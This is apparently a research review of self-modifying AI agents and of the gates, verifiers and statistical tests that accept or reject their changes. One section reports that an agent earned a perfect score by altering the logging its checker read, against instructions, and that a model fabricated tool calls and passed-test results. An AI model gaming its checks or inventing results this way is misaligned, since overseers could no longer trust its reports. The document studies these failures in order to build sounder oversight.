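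The agents could not change the model's weights, the benchmarks, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue from cases like this that auditors should track changes to the harness as well as retraining. They point out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so nobody examines a harness that changes between assessments. They hypothesize that rewriting the harness can keep extending what a frozen model can do, up to some limit, and have designed but not run an experiment to test this.

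### Gains, comparisons and cost

The 2025 results come from agents edited by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so they are evidence about the method rather than about what coding agents can do now. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had built a more precise file editor and had begun making several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best one. Many edits failed, and only 51% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

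Zhang and colleagues also ran three simplified versions. The Polyglot scores below come from a smaller set of tasks than the figures above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The comparison suggests that the archive helps, and that improved agents make better edits than the original agent. However, a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run of either of the last two versions cost about $10,000. The extra spending may explain part of the difference.

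Selecting agents by their benchmark scores may produce agents that are good only at that benchmark. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents in new settings. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice the original agent's share. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its harness raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. The harness that had evolved on Polyglot carried over less well, raising the newer model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

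### A perfect score without a repair

In another run, the researchers tried to stop the model from inventing tool calls. When its input was very long, it sometimes wrote out a call and a made-up result, such as a list of passed tests, without using any tool. They scored each agent out of 2.0 on how well it prevented this.

One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem, while another scored 2.0 after only two edits without solving it. The second agent had changed the logging that the checker relied on, despite an instruction not to, so the checker could no longer detect the fault.

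This kind of gaming occurred even though the researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and it was more common when they did not hide it. Hiding the code wasn't enough because the checker examined records that the agent's own code produced. The agent could therefore raise its score by behaving better or by changing the records, and changing the records may be much easier. RFC 9334 separates the component that takes measurements from the component it measures for the same reason.

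The sandbox that runs the tools could record each call itself, out of the agent's reach. This would be better than signing the agent's log, which would not have made the log true. If the agent then invents a call, that call will be missing from the sandbox's record. Attestation suits this arrangement well because, although the agent changes in every round, the recorder and the checker can stay the same, so a verifier can compare those two with fixed reference values throughout the run.

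The main experiments better separated the agent from its evaluator, because the benchmarks' own tests judged the code that each agent submitted. However, the model that proposed improvements on SWE-bench could see those tests, so answers could have leaked into an agent's design. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. Separation also can't correct for poorly chosen tests, since an agent may find a weakness in the tasks without touching the evaluator.

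### What successors can edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing its own code is itself a coding task. An agent that gets better at reviewing research papers, for example, doesn't thereby get better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the system also rewrite the part that decides what to change and makes the change.

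| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and working methods | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for proposing changes | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one experiment |
| Evaluator and tasks | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |

In a test of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, Hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71%. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero, and a version researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, which was not significantly different from Hyperagents' score statistically. The starting agent also scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

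A transfer test gave better evidence that the system had improved its ability to improve. The researchers tested the editing procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot training on a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, these procedures produced graders with a median accuracy of 63%, while the original procedure's graders scored zero.

The researchers kept the evaluator fixed partly to prevent the system from gaming it. In one side experiment, they let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rewritten rule did somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than the human-designed rule, but the differences could be due to chance.

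Other successors have moved the boundary. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, and Kaptein and colleagues' check would not detect changes made then. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve too. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), it adopts a new evaluator only if that evaluator beats the current one on a fixed set of known answers, so even this system keeps one standard that it cannot edit. Without such a standard, a new evaluator could win by being more lenient. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that accepting more updates does not show that a revised verifier is better.

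Luo and colleagues report that, in work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, an agent's own score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. A score pooled over its descendants was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.78. Testing only an agent's present ability may therefore reveal little about how an edit will affect later edits.

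An average score can also hide losses. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports 16 runs of harness evolution with GPT-5.4, using four methods, including Hyperagents. The selected agent from each run was tested eight times on every task. All 16 agents solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, but each also failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the original had solved. In one Hyperagents run on banking tasks, the average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points even though the agent failed every attempt at ten tasks the original had solved. If one of those ten had tested whether the agent refuses a fraudulent transfer, a gate that checked only the average would still have accepted the new version.

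### Progress without proof

These systems are strong evidence that engineering can widen the scope of self-modification. Nobody proved that any of their edits was beneficial, and a gate that required proof would have rejected nearly all of them, including the most useful. Tests also seem to help such systems improve. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with a system called VERSE, an agent that revised its own harness without running checks never beat its starting version on validation tasks. With checks, it solved 41.05% of a separate set of tasks, against 39.20% for a system with a fixed improver, although the experiment had only one run per condition.

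The agents in both Zhang papers ran in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and people monitored the experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserved every working version and its ancestry, which let the researchers trace the false perfect score to a particular edit. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour.

Jeff Clune, a co-author of both papers, argues more broadly in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that somebody will build self-improving AI in any case, that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and that similar methods can find and repair weaknesses in AI systems. He has co-founded a company that develops self-improving AI, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion, but the claim about finding weaknesses can be tested independently.

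The Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments tested whether agents could code, not whether they were safe. The sandbox provided most of the safety, and the researchers did not deploy the agents in real software development. The experiments show that unverified edits can be tried at low risk in a sandbox, but not that a high-scoring agent is safe outside one. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable.

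The archive also makes it easy to return to an earlier version, if it holds an exact copy. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports that restoring a saved copy brought back an agent's old behaviour exactly, while generating a new edit to undo the change did not. It also reports that accepted changes had turned 18 tasks from failure to success and 20 from success to failure. The average effect was close to zero, so an operator watching only the average might see no reason to roll anything back.

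### Robots

A coding agent can fail a test in a sandbox without harming anyone, but a robot's test may do damage that rollback cannot undo. Luo and colleagues add that practice wears out grippers and shifts the robot's calibration.

The tests are also less reliable for robots, because software can be tested by running it, whereas a robot's success often has to be judged by a person, a sensor or a trained detector. Suppose a detector counts a grasp as successful when the gripper closes around a cup, but cannot sense that the cup has cracked. The robot may then learn to grip too hard, raising its measured success rate while breaking more cups.

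*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such verifiers, explains how one error can spread. The same verifier may select training examples, rank competing versions, supply the reward during training and decide whether the robot may carry out an action. A mistake in it affects all four uses, and each time it looks like a correct result. Training also searches for whatever scores well, so even a rare mistake can make the score useless if training finds it.

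Luo and colleagues also cite a simulated study in which an agent revised its skills over 123 rounds. The changes it deployed kept passing their tests, but the agent never succeeded at the target task.

They recommend keeping the check on outcomes where the improving system cannot change it. They also recommend screening proposed changes in simulation or on stored recordings, then trying only the few that pass on real hardware. This reduces the number of dangerous trials, but a simulation may leave out what the detector misses. In the example, if the simulated cup cannot crack, the stronger grip would pass the screening and be tried on the real robot.

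## A program-repair experiment: more search against wider permissions

A self-modifying agent's test score can rise because the agent gets better at finding solutions that were always available to it, or because a change in its permissions makes new ones available. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores don't separate these causes. In October 2026, Lu published an experiment small enough to separate them completely. In it, a search program repairs tiny logic programs, and Lu computed every repair it could make, so the results don't depend on a sample.

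### The tree, the mask and the checker

Each logic program takes a row of inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them in pairs until one value remains. With eight inputs, four operators combine the inputs, two combine the results, and one at the top produces the output. There are three kinds of operator:

- AND gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1.
- OR gives 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

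A mask determines which operators the search may change. The narrow mask lets it change only the four lowest, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible programs. The full mask lets it change all seven, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187. Each program computes a different function, so the search can reach as many target functions as there are programs under each mask.

The task is to find a permitted program that computes a given target function. An exact checker accepts a candidate only if it gives the right output on all 256 possible inputs. The checker is a sound update gate because it never accepts a wrong program, and a complete one because it never rejects a permitted program that is right.

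### What feedback achieves

Lu compared two search methods that go through the permitted programs in the same shuffled order. The blind method submits one program after another until the checker accepts one. The feedback method receives a counterexample after each rejection, which is the first input on which the rejected program was wrong. It then skips every later program that fails on a counterexample it has already seen.

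Lu ran both methods on every reachable target, using 16 different search orders. Under the full mask, the blind method needed 1,094 checker calls on average and the feedback method needed 10.42. Across all the targets, the right program occupies each of the 2,187 positions once, so the blind method's average is simply the average position. The feedback method's average is about what one would expect if each counterexample ruled out half of the remaining candidates, because halving 2,187 eleven times leaves roughly one.

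Feedback made no additional targets reachable. A correct program gives the right output on every input, so no counterexample can rule it out. Both methods therefore stop at the same program, but the feedback method skips some of the incorrect programs that come before it. If the mask permits no correct program, both methods fail.

The hundredfold reduction applies only to checker calls. The feedback method also has to compare its remaining candidates with each counterexample, which Lu counts separately. The reduction would matter most where each check takes a lot of time or effort, as with a long test suite or a human review.

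### A repair that no permitted edit can make

A version with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows why some targets stay out of reach. One operator joins *a* and *b*, another joins *c* and *d*, and the top operator joins the two halves. The mask lets the search change the two lower operators but fixes the top one as AND. The target is

(*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND *d*).

On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the target gives 1. The table shows what the programs give.

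| Operator joining *a* and *b* | Left half | Right half | Output with AND at the top | Output with OR at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right half is 0 whichever operator joins *c* and *d*, because all three operators give 0 when both inputs are 0. The top operator, AND, then makes the output 0. All nine permitted programs are therefore wrong on this input, so more attempts would not help. If the mask also lets the search change the top operator, the search can solve the task by setting that operator to OR and the other two to AND.

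The same argument works for larger trees, with every input in the left half set to 1 and every input in the right half to 0. In the eight-input tree, a mask that frees every operator except the top one reaches 729 functions, but not the corresponding target.

Such a proof holds only if the search is limited to the edits it covers. If the search could also insert a NOT, which turns 0 into 1, the right half could give 1 and the argument would fail. The limit also has to be enforced because, as Lu points out, an advisory limit excludes nothing. A remote party relying on the proof would need evidence that the mask is in force, which attestation can provide by measuring the software that enforces the mask.

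For more complicated programs, software can sometimes find the proof. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) describes NOPE, a tool that translates the set of permitted programs into a single program and uses standard analysis to show that no permitted program meets the specification. It succeeded on 59 of 132 test problems. Existing solvers timed out without proving any of these impossible.

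### Permissions in use and permissions available

Some permissions are available to an agent but off by default. Lu therefore defines a system's native reach as the set of tasks that have an acceptable solution under its default settings, and its closure frontier as the set of tasks that have one under at least one configuration the system already allows.

Lu illustrates the difference with another small family of programs. Each target is the XOR of a subset of six variables, so there are 64 targets. A limit controls how many variables a program may use.

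| Default limit | Highest available limit | Targets in native reach | Targets in closure frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 42 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 4 | 57 | 57 |

Raising the default from 0 to 3 lets the system do more without special permission, but every added target was already available. Raising both limits to 4 makes 15 new targets available. Better search changes none of these numbers. With the limit at 3, a search that guesses subsets at random finds a given three-variable target in 1 of 64 attempts, while one that computes the answer directly in half of its attempts succeeds about 51% of the time. At that limit, both always fail on a four-variable target.

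Lu proves that if a changed system can solve a task outside the old frontier, either the old permissions ruled out the new solution or the old checker would have rejected it. Better search can't be the explanation. The distinction between permissions and checker is less firm, because an engineer can enforce the same rule in either place. For example, the same programs would be accepted whether the mask forbade changes to the top operator or the checker rejected any program in which that operator had changed.

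Showing that the frontier has grown requires ruling out every solution the old system could have used. A higher benchmark score can't do that, because when a new version of a coding agent solves a problem its ancestor failed, the ancestor might have solved it with more attempts.

The distinction still holds when a system rewrites its own search method, including the part that proposes later rewrites. Lu proves that if one fixed set of permissions, checking rules and resource limits governs every version, the tasks that at least one version could solve stay within the same complexity class, a group of problems defined by the resources needed to check them. A later version may solve tasks that its predecessor could not, but only within those shared limits.

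### Why wider permissions can make search worse

A task in the frontier has an acceptable solution, but a given search may never find it. Lu's trees contain so few programs that any search finishes. With infinitely many candidates, feedback can determine which programs a method ever finds. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, prove that if a searcher has limited memory, restricting the size of the counterexamples lets it find programs in some classes that it could not find otherwise, and prevents it from finding programs in others. The same programs are accepted in every case, but users of such a system would see different results.

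Widening permissions also gives the search more wrong candidates. In Lu's experiment, a blind search of the 81 programs under the narrow mask would take 41 calls on average, compared with 1,094 under the full mask. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, found a similar effect in five leading tools that write logical formulas to meet a specification. They gave each tool 180 problems and six increasingly expressive languages for the answers. Richer languages made some problems solvable, but every tool also began to fail on problems it had solved with a simpler language. One tool could not solve a certain problem with equations alone, solved it in 0.32 seconds once inequalities were allowed, and took 68 seconds with full integer arithmetic.

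The effect is worse when the checker can accept wrong results. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, tried two automatic repair systems on 69 real defects in open-source software. Both systems judged each patch by running tests. Allowing more kinds of edit gave the systems a larger set of possible patches, which included correct ones for more defects, yet the systems often found correct patches for fewer. The larger set took longer to search and contained more wrong patches that passed the tests, so a system often accepted one of those first. These wrong patches were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones for most of the software, but only tens of times as common for the programming language PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other project.

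### Wider is not safer

A fixed operator may serve a purpose even when the checker is exact. Suppose the left half of a program's tree tests whether an invoice is valid and the right half tests whether the supplier is registered. With AND fixed at the top, no edit below it can make the program pay when either half gives 0. If the top operator can change, an edit can make the program pay in that case, and the checker will accept the edited program if somebody gives the checker the wrong target.

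An unsound checker can enlarge the accepted set by accepting incorrect repairs. Lu's example is a program that looks up an entry in a list of three and should return a default value for any position outside the list. One repair checks only whether the position is too high. It passes four tests, at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but at position −1 it returns the last entry instead of the default. A checker that tries all eight positions in the specification rejects it. Lu's definitions require a sound checker, so the extra repairs accepted by the four-test checker do not count as greater reach.

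*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with real language models. Seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games, wrote their own tests for those programs, and could revise both over ten rounds. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. This can happen without the model cheating, because a test can rest on the same mistaken assumption as the program.

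Guo and colleagues then added an audit that the models could neither see nor edit. It compared each new program with the current one in hidden games and returned only its decision to accept or reject the change. In a test on the game Breakout, four models made the same number of proposals with and without the audit, which raised the average final score from 7.7 to 15.4. The best scores during the runs were similar, so the audit helped mainly by stopping the models from overwriting good programs. Showing the models the audit's scores usually made the results worse. The audit also made mistakes, and in one run it accepted a program that scored higher in the hidden games but lower in the final evaluation.

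### How far the experiment carries

Lu's experiment involved no neural network, and the search program repaired other programs, not itself. More importantly, the checker had a complete table of right answers. An AI agent that edits its own prompt or code rarely has such a table, and no checker can decide every question about the behaviour of programs in general. The proof that search leaves the accepted set unchanged still applies to such an agent, as long as its permissions and checker stay fixed. But the proof is less useful there, because it may be impossible to list what the checker would accept or to say how much of it is safe.

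Sometimes the missing information is what people want. Lu considers a case in which a person privately chooses one of two incompatible goals. A checker that doesn't know which goal was chosen, and must be correct either way, cannot accept any answer. Neither more search nor a better checker will help until someone reveals the choice.

When the goal is clear, engineers can improve the checker itself instead of searching longer or loosening permissions. To compare two XOR programs with 60 variables by testing, a checker would have to try 2⁶⁰ inputs, about a quintillion. It can get the same answer by comparing which variables each program uses. This makes an exact check practical where a gate might otherwise have had to rely on a few tests.

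AI is beginning to do this for ordinary software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort. If they become easy enough to repeat after every edit, an update gate could require them for changes that now only have to pass tests.

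A system may also propose a better checker for its own changes. Lu warns that somebody has to establish the new checker's soundness again before it replaces the old one, and that checking the form of its code is not enough.

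## Statistical checks and proofs over many self-modifications

A gate that nobody has proved sound will sometimes accept an unsafe change, and the chance of at least one such mistake grows as the system keeps modifying itself. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it stops 500 unsafe changes in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

In March 2026, Scrivens analysed whether a gate can screen an endless series of changes, keep the accumulated risk bounded and still let the system improve. Scrivens found this very hard for gates that screen changes by their visible features, but possible for gates that accept only small departures from a version known to be safe.

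### Two rates and two conditions

Two rates describe how the gate treats the *n*th change:

- The false acceptance rate, *δₙ*, is the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe.
- The true acceptance rate, TPRₙ (from "true positive rate"), is the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is safe.

A sound gate has *δₙ* = 0 at every step, and a complete gate has TPRₙ = 1. Scrivens asks for less:

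1. The total *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + *δ*₃ + … is finite.
2. The total TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition limits accumulated risk. If every proposal were unsafe, the total would be the expected number of unsafe changes that the gate ever accepts. A constant rate of accepting unsafe changes, if above zero, adds up to infinity, so the gate has to become stricter over time. A finite total still allows mistakes but leaves some chance that the gate never makes one. The second condition rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually refusing everything.

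### Why strictness is costly for a classifier

A classifier gate computes some features of a proposed change, such as its size or its score on a short test, and accepts the change if the features look safe. Scrivens assumes that an unsafe change can have any features that a safe change can have. A limit on the gate follows from this assumption in four steps.

1. For features *x*, let *q*(*x*) be how common they are among safe changes divided by how common they are among unsafe ones.
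2. The gate accepts changes whose features fall in some set *A*. Then *δ* is the share of unsafe changes that fall in *A*, and TPR is the average of *q*(*x*) over all unsafe changes, counting those outside *A* as zero.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives for any number *α* above 1: TPR ≤ (average of *q*(*x*)^*α*)^(1/*α*) × *δ*^(1 − 1/*α*).
4. The first factor depends on how different safe and unsafe changes look, and no choice of gate can alter it. Call it *C*, and write *β* for 1 − 1/*α*, which lies between 0 and 1.

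The result is

TPR ≤ *C* × *δ*ᵝ.

As *δ* falls towards zero, it forces TPR down too. Suppose the gate follows the schedule *δₙ* = 0.1/*n*², which adds up to about 0.16. In the bell-curve case described below, *C* can be 2.72 and *β* can be 2/3, so TPRₙ is at most 0.59/*n*^(4/3). These limits add up to about 2.1, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept at most about two on average, however long the system ran. Scrivens proves that the sum of TPRₙ is finite for every schedule that falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ with *p* above 1, provided that *C* is finite for a suitable *α*.

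One exception to this conflict is the schedule 1/(*n* × (ln *n*)²), which falls more slowly but still has a finite total. The limit on TPR still holds at each step, but those limits now add up to infinity, and Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier may meet both conditions. Such a classifier would accept safe changes very rarely.

### A million changes

No real system makes infinitely many changes, so Scrivens also works out the most that a classifier can accept in a fixed number of steps. The best plan is to spread the permitted risk evenly across the steps. For a million changes and a total risk of 1, *δ* is one in a million at each step.

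Suppose the gate gives each change a single score. The scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, and the average safe score is one standard deviation above the average unsafe score. This distance is called the separation.

- Only one unsafe change in a million scores more than 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, so the gate sets its threshold there.
- The threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average.
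- About 0.0087% of safe changes score that high, which is 87 in a million.

Given a million safe changes, a sound gate that accepts half of them would accept 500,000. The classifier's total rises only from about 33 for ten thousand changes to 87 for a million.

The figure of 87 is calculated as if every proposal were safe, and the total risk of 1 as if every proposal were unsafe. Real proposals are a mixture, so the risk depends on the share that are unsafe. If one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, a million proposals include 1,000 unsafe ones, and a gate with a *δ* of one in a thousand would accept one of them on average. At that *δ*, the same classifier accepts 1.8% of safe changes, or about 18,300. Making the system propose fewer unsafe changes can therefore help more than improving the gate. However, the developer has to know the share of unsafe proposals, which may rise as the system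 changes.

### Staying close to a safe version

Scrivens calls the alternative a ball verifier, though it is an update gate and not the verifier of an attestation exchange. It starts from a version of the system that somebody has certified as safe, and uses two numbers:

- *m*, the safety margin, is how far the system's behaviour can shift before it becomes unsafe.
- *L* is a bound on sensitivity. If the weights move by a distance *x*, the behaviour shifts by at most *L* × *x*.

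The gate accepts a new version only if its weights lie within the radius

*r* = *m*/*L*

of the certified version. The behaviour then shifts by less than *L* × *r* = *m*, so it stays safe. The gate only has to compute a distance and never has to run the new version.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) applied this to a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The margin, the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle on 100 fixed routes, was 0.326. With an estimated *L* of 44.57, the radius was 0.0073. The gate accepted 500 tiny random changes in a row, and all were safe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a simulation.

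The radius sets how far the system may modify itself, and engineering can increase it. On the same network, the radius is 37 times as large if the system may change only the weights that set how quickly its neurons respond. Using a proven value of *L* instead of an estimate can shrink the radius severely. For a network of 17,408 weights, the value Scrivens could prove was nearly 770 times the estimate, which cut the radius from 0.0238 to 0.00003.

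The guarantee also covers only the fixed routes. If someone moves an obstacle, the margin has to be measured again.

An attestation verifier cannot compute this distance from hashes, so the gate has to compute it and issue a reference value for each version it accepts.

### The test on GPT-2

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. The changes affected 147,456 weights that fine-tuning had added to the model. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3.

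The margin was 16.31. Probing the model in 100 random directions, with a fivefold safety factor, gave an estimate of 0.168 for *L*. The formula gave a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the overall size of the added weights. All 50 random changes tested inside this radius were safe, as were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The gate's true positive rate, the share of safe changes it accepted, was about 0.35.

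The guarantee of zero false acceptances holds only if the true *L* is no higher than the estimate. A hundred random directions can easily miss the most sensitive one, and training, unlike a random change, may move the system in exactly that direction. The 50 safe results are weak evidence on their own, since a true failure rate of nearly 6% would produce them about one time in twenty.

The cap also made the test a weak check of the formula. All eight unsafe changes lay more than about 3.8 away, which is 1.5 times the capped radius. If any of them lay closer than 97, the estimate of *L* was too low.

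Scrivens derives a bound on *L* for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The bound doesn't have to be estimated, but the resulting radius fits only about three ordinary fine-tuning steps for GPT-2 and about two for a model with 7 billion parameters. Perplexity is also a poor stand-in for safety, because a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice.

### How fair the comparison is

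The figure of 500,000 depends on the ball verifier accepting half of all safe changes, which requires the changes to be tiny. Neither the verifier nor the classifiers are much use for large random changes. The classifiers in the 240-weight experiment had to classify changes about 30 times larger than the tiny ones, and Scrivens calculates that the ball verifier would accept fewer than one in a million of those. The classifiers would do little better under a strict risk limit. In three other simulated robots, the measured separation was between 0.06 and 0.09, and at that level the best classifier accepts fewer than two safe changes in a million.

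When changes are small enough to stay within the radius, all of them are safe, and Scrivens acknowledges that no gate is needed. Scrivens also acknowledges that a classifier may work well if developers restrict the possible changes beforehand. The ball verifier's advantage comes from relying on a region known to contain no unsafe versions. A classifier that measured the distance from the certified version could apply the same rule, and the theorem would not rule it out, because safe and unsafe changes do not overlap in that region.

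Scrivens reports that 18 classifiers failed the two conditions on the 240-weight network. Any gate with a constant error rate above zero must fail over an infinite series, so the error rates are better evidence than the failures. Five standard classifiers wrongly accepted between 20% and 30% of unsafe changes.

The region also has to contain better versions of the system. For the robot that steers around obstacles, a guided search inside the radius raised the performance score by about 3% and used up 95% of the permitted distance. Going further requires certifying the new version, measuring its margin and sensitivity, and setting a new radius around it. Scrivens repeated this ten times on each of three tasks. The table gives values for the first and last rounds, and the units for the margins differ between tasks.

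| Task | Margin | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Robot steering around obstacles | 0.357 to 0.050 | 0.050 to 0.007 |
| Robot arm without obstacles | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.074 to 0.780 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 0.046 to 0.001 | 0.084 to 0.005 |

Performance improved on all three tasks. Without obstacles, the better arm was also further from the safety limit, so its permitted scope grew. With obstacles, the best movements passed close to them, and the scope shrank almost to nothing. In one of five runs on that task, the gate wrongly accepted 6 of 400 changes. This could not have happened with correct values of *m* and *L*, so at least one estimate was wrong.

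Each new radius also inherits the weaknesses of the test that certified its centre. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 200 steps. Of these, 158 stayed within the current radius, and the other 42 triggered a safety test of ten hostile prompts, which the model always passed. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 versions tested failed, as did the final model. The gate had accepted about the same share of steps as before, because it measures distance, not the model's responses to the prompts. Scrivens therefore presents the experiment as a test of the mechanism, not of the model's safety.

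### Gathering more evidence for each change

Scrivens's theorem limits how different safe and unsafe changes can look to the gate. A gate that tests each change on more examples can exceed any such limit, because averages over more examples are more precise. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to replace the original Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests.

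Their gate has an error budget for the whole series, for example a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. It can allot the *k*th test an error probability of

*αₖ* = 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)),

and these add up to 0.05. If a real improvement raises the average score by *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the gate accepts it with a probability of at least 90% when the number of fresh test examples exceeds

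(2/*μ*²) × (√ln(1/*αₖ*) + √ln 10)².

For an improvement of five percentage points, this comes to about 9,500 examples for the first change, 25,000 for the thousandth and 40,000 for the millionth. The gate becomes far stricter, on the kind of schedule that Scrivens's theorem covers, yet its TPR for such improvements never falls below 0.9. Testing later changes on more examples avoids the conflict. The number of examples needed rises slowly with the number of changes, but much faster as improvements get smaller, because halving *μ* quadruples it.

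Skipping this evidence is risky. In a numerical experiment, Wu and colleagues ran a gate that evaluated each change on only eight tasks. In 76.5% of the 40-round runs, the gate accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

A strict budget can also lead a gate to refuse changes indefinitely, a limitation that *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) acknowledges in the gate it describes. To avoid this, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the system worse by more than a set tolerance. In tests across three benchmarks and two language models, when a gate accepted any change that scored higher, on average 45.59% of the accepted changes were no better than the versions they replaced. With the new gate, the figure was 2.78%, and the systems also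 ended with higher scores than under stricter statistical gates. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing test examples biases the results.

Limiting the share of accepted changes that are harmful is suitable when people can reverse the mistakes. A 5% limit would allow 50 harmful changes among 1,000 accepted ones, which may be tolerable for a system that answers trivia questions but not for one that controls a chemical plant.

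Both methods measure an average score, so they can miss rare failures. For example, a random sample of 40,000 invoices would almost certainly not include the code that makes the invoice program described earlier pay a stranger. Wu and colleagues make clear that their test certifies improvement on a stated objective. The test also requires a test procedure and an error budget that the system cannot alter.

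### The Two-Gate rule

One way to control accumulated error is to collect separate evidence for each change. Another is to limit in advance the whole range of models the system can become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows why such a limit matters, using the example of a system that modifies its own mathematical formula.

The system sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes according to whether a polynomial, such as *x*² − 0.25, is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign up to *d* times. With 20 training examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect match is no evidence of how the system will classify new numbers. Suppose the system may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its own measure of success. Each step can look like progress, because a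 higher degree never fits the training examples worse. Without a limit on the degree, the system can end up memorising its data instead of learning from them.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d*, it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the VC dimension of everything it can reach has a fixed limit. The guarantee means that enough examples will bring the system close to the best model available, whatever the source of the data.

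The limit has to apply to all the reachable models together. Suppose each version of a system contains a single fixed rule, so no version has any flexibility. The system can still match any data if it can replace that rule with any other.

The Two-Gate rule enforces this. Before looking at the validation data, which are examples kept apart from training, the developer chooses a family of models whose VC dimension is at most *K*. The gate accepts a change only if it passes two checks:

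1. **Validation.** The new model's error on the validation data is lower than the old model's by at least 2*ε* + *τ*.
2. **Capacity.** Every model that the changed system could choose belongs to the fixed family.

Here *τ* is the smallest real improvement the developer wants, and *ε* is the most by which validation error is likely to differ from true error for any model in the family. The new model's true error is at most its validation error plus *ε*. That sum is at most the old model's validation error minus *ε* and *τ*, which is at most the old model's true error minus *τ*. Each accepted change therefore reduces the true error by at least *τ*.

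For example, suppose *ε* is 2 percentage points and *τ* is 1. A model with a validation error of 20% can be replaced only by one with an error of 15% or less. The true error then falls by at least 1 point.

Under this rule, *ε* covers every model in the family at once. The overall probability of a mistake is therefore the same after a thousand accepted changes as after one, and the gate can keep using the same validation data.

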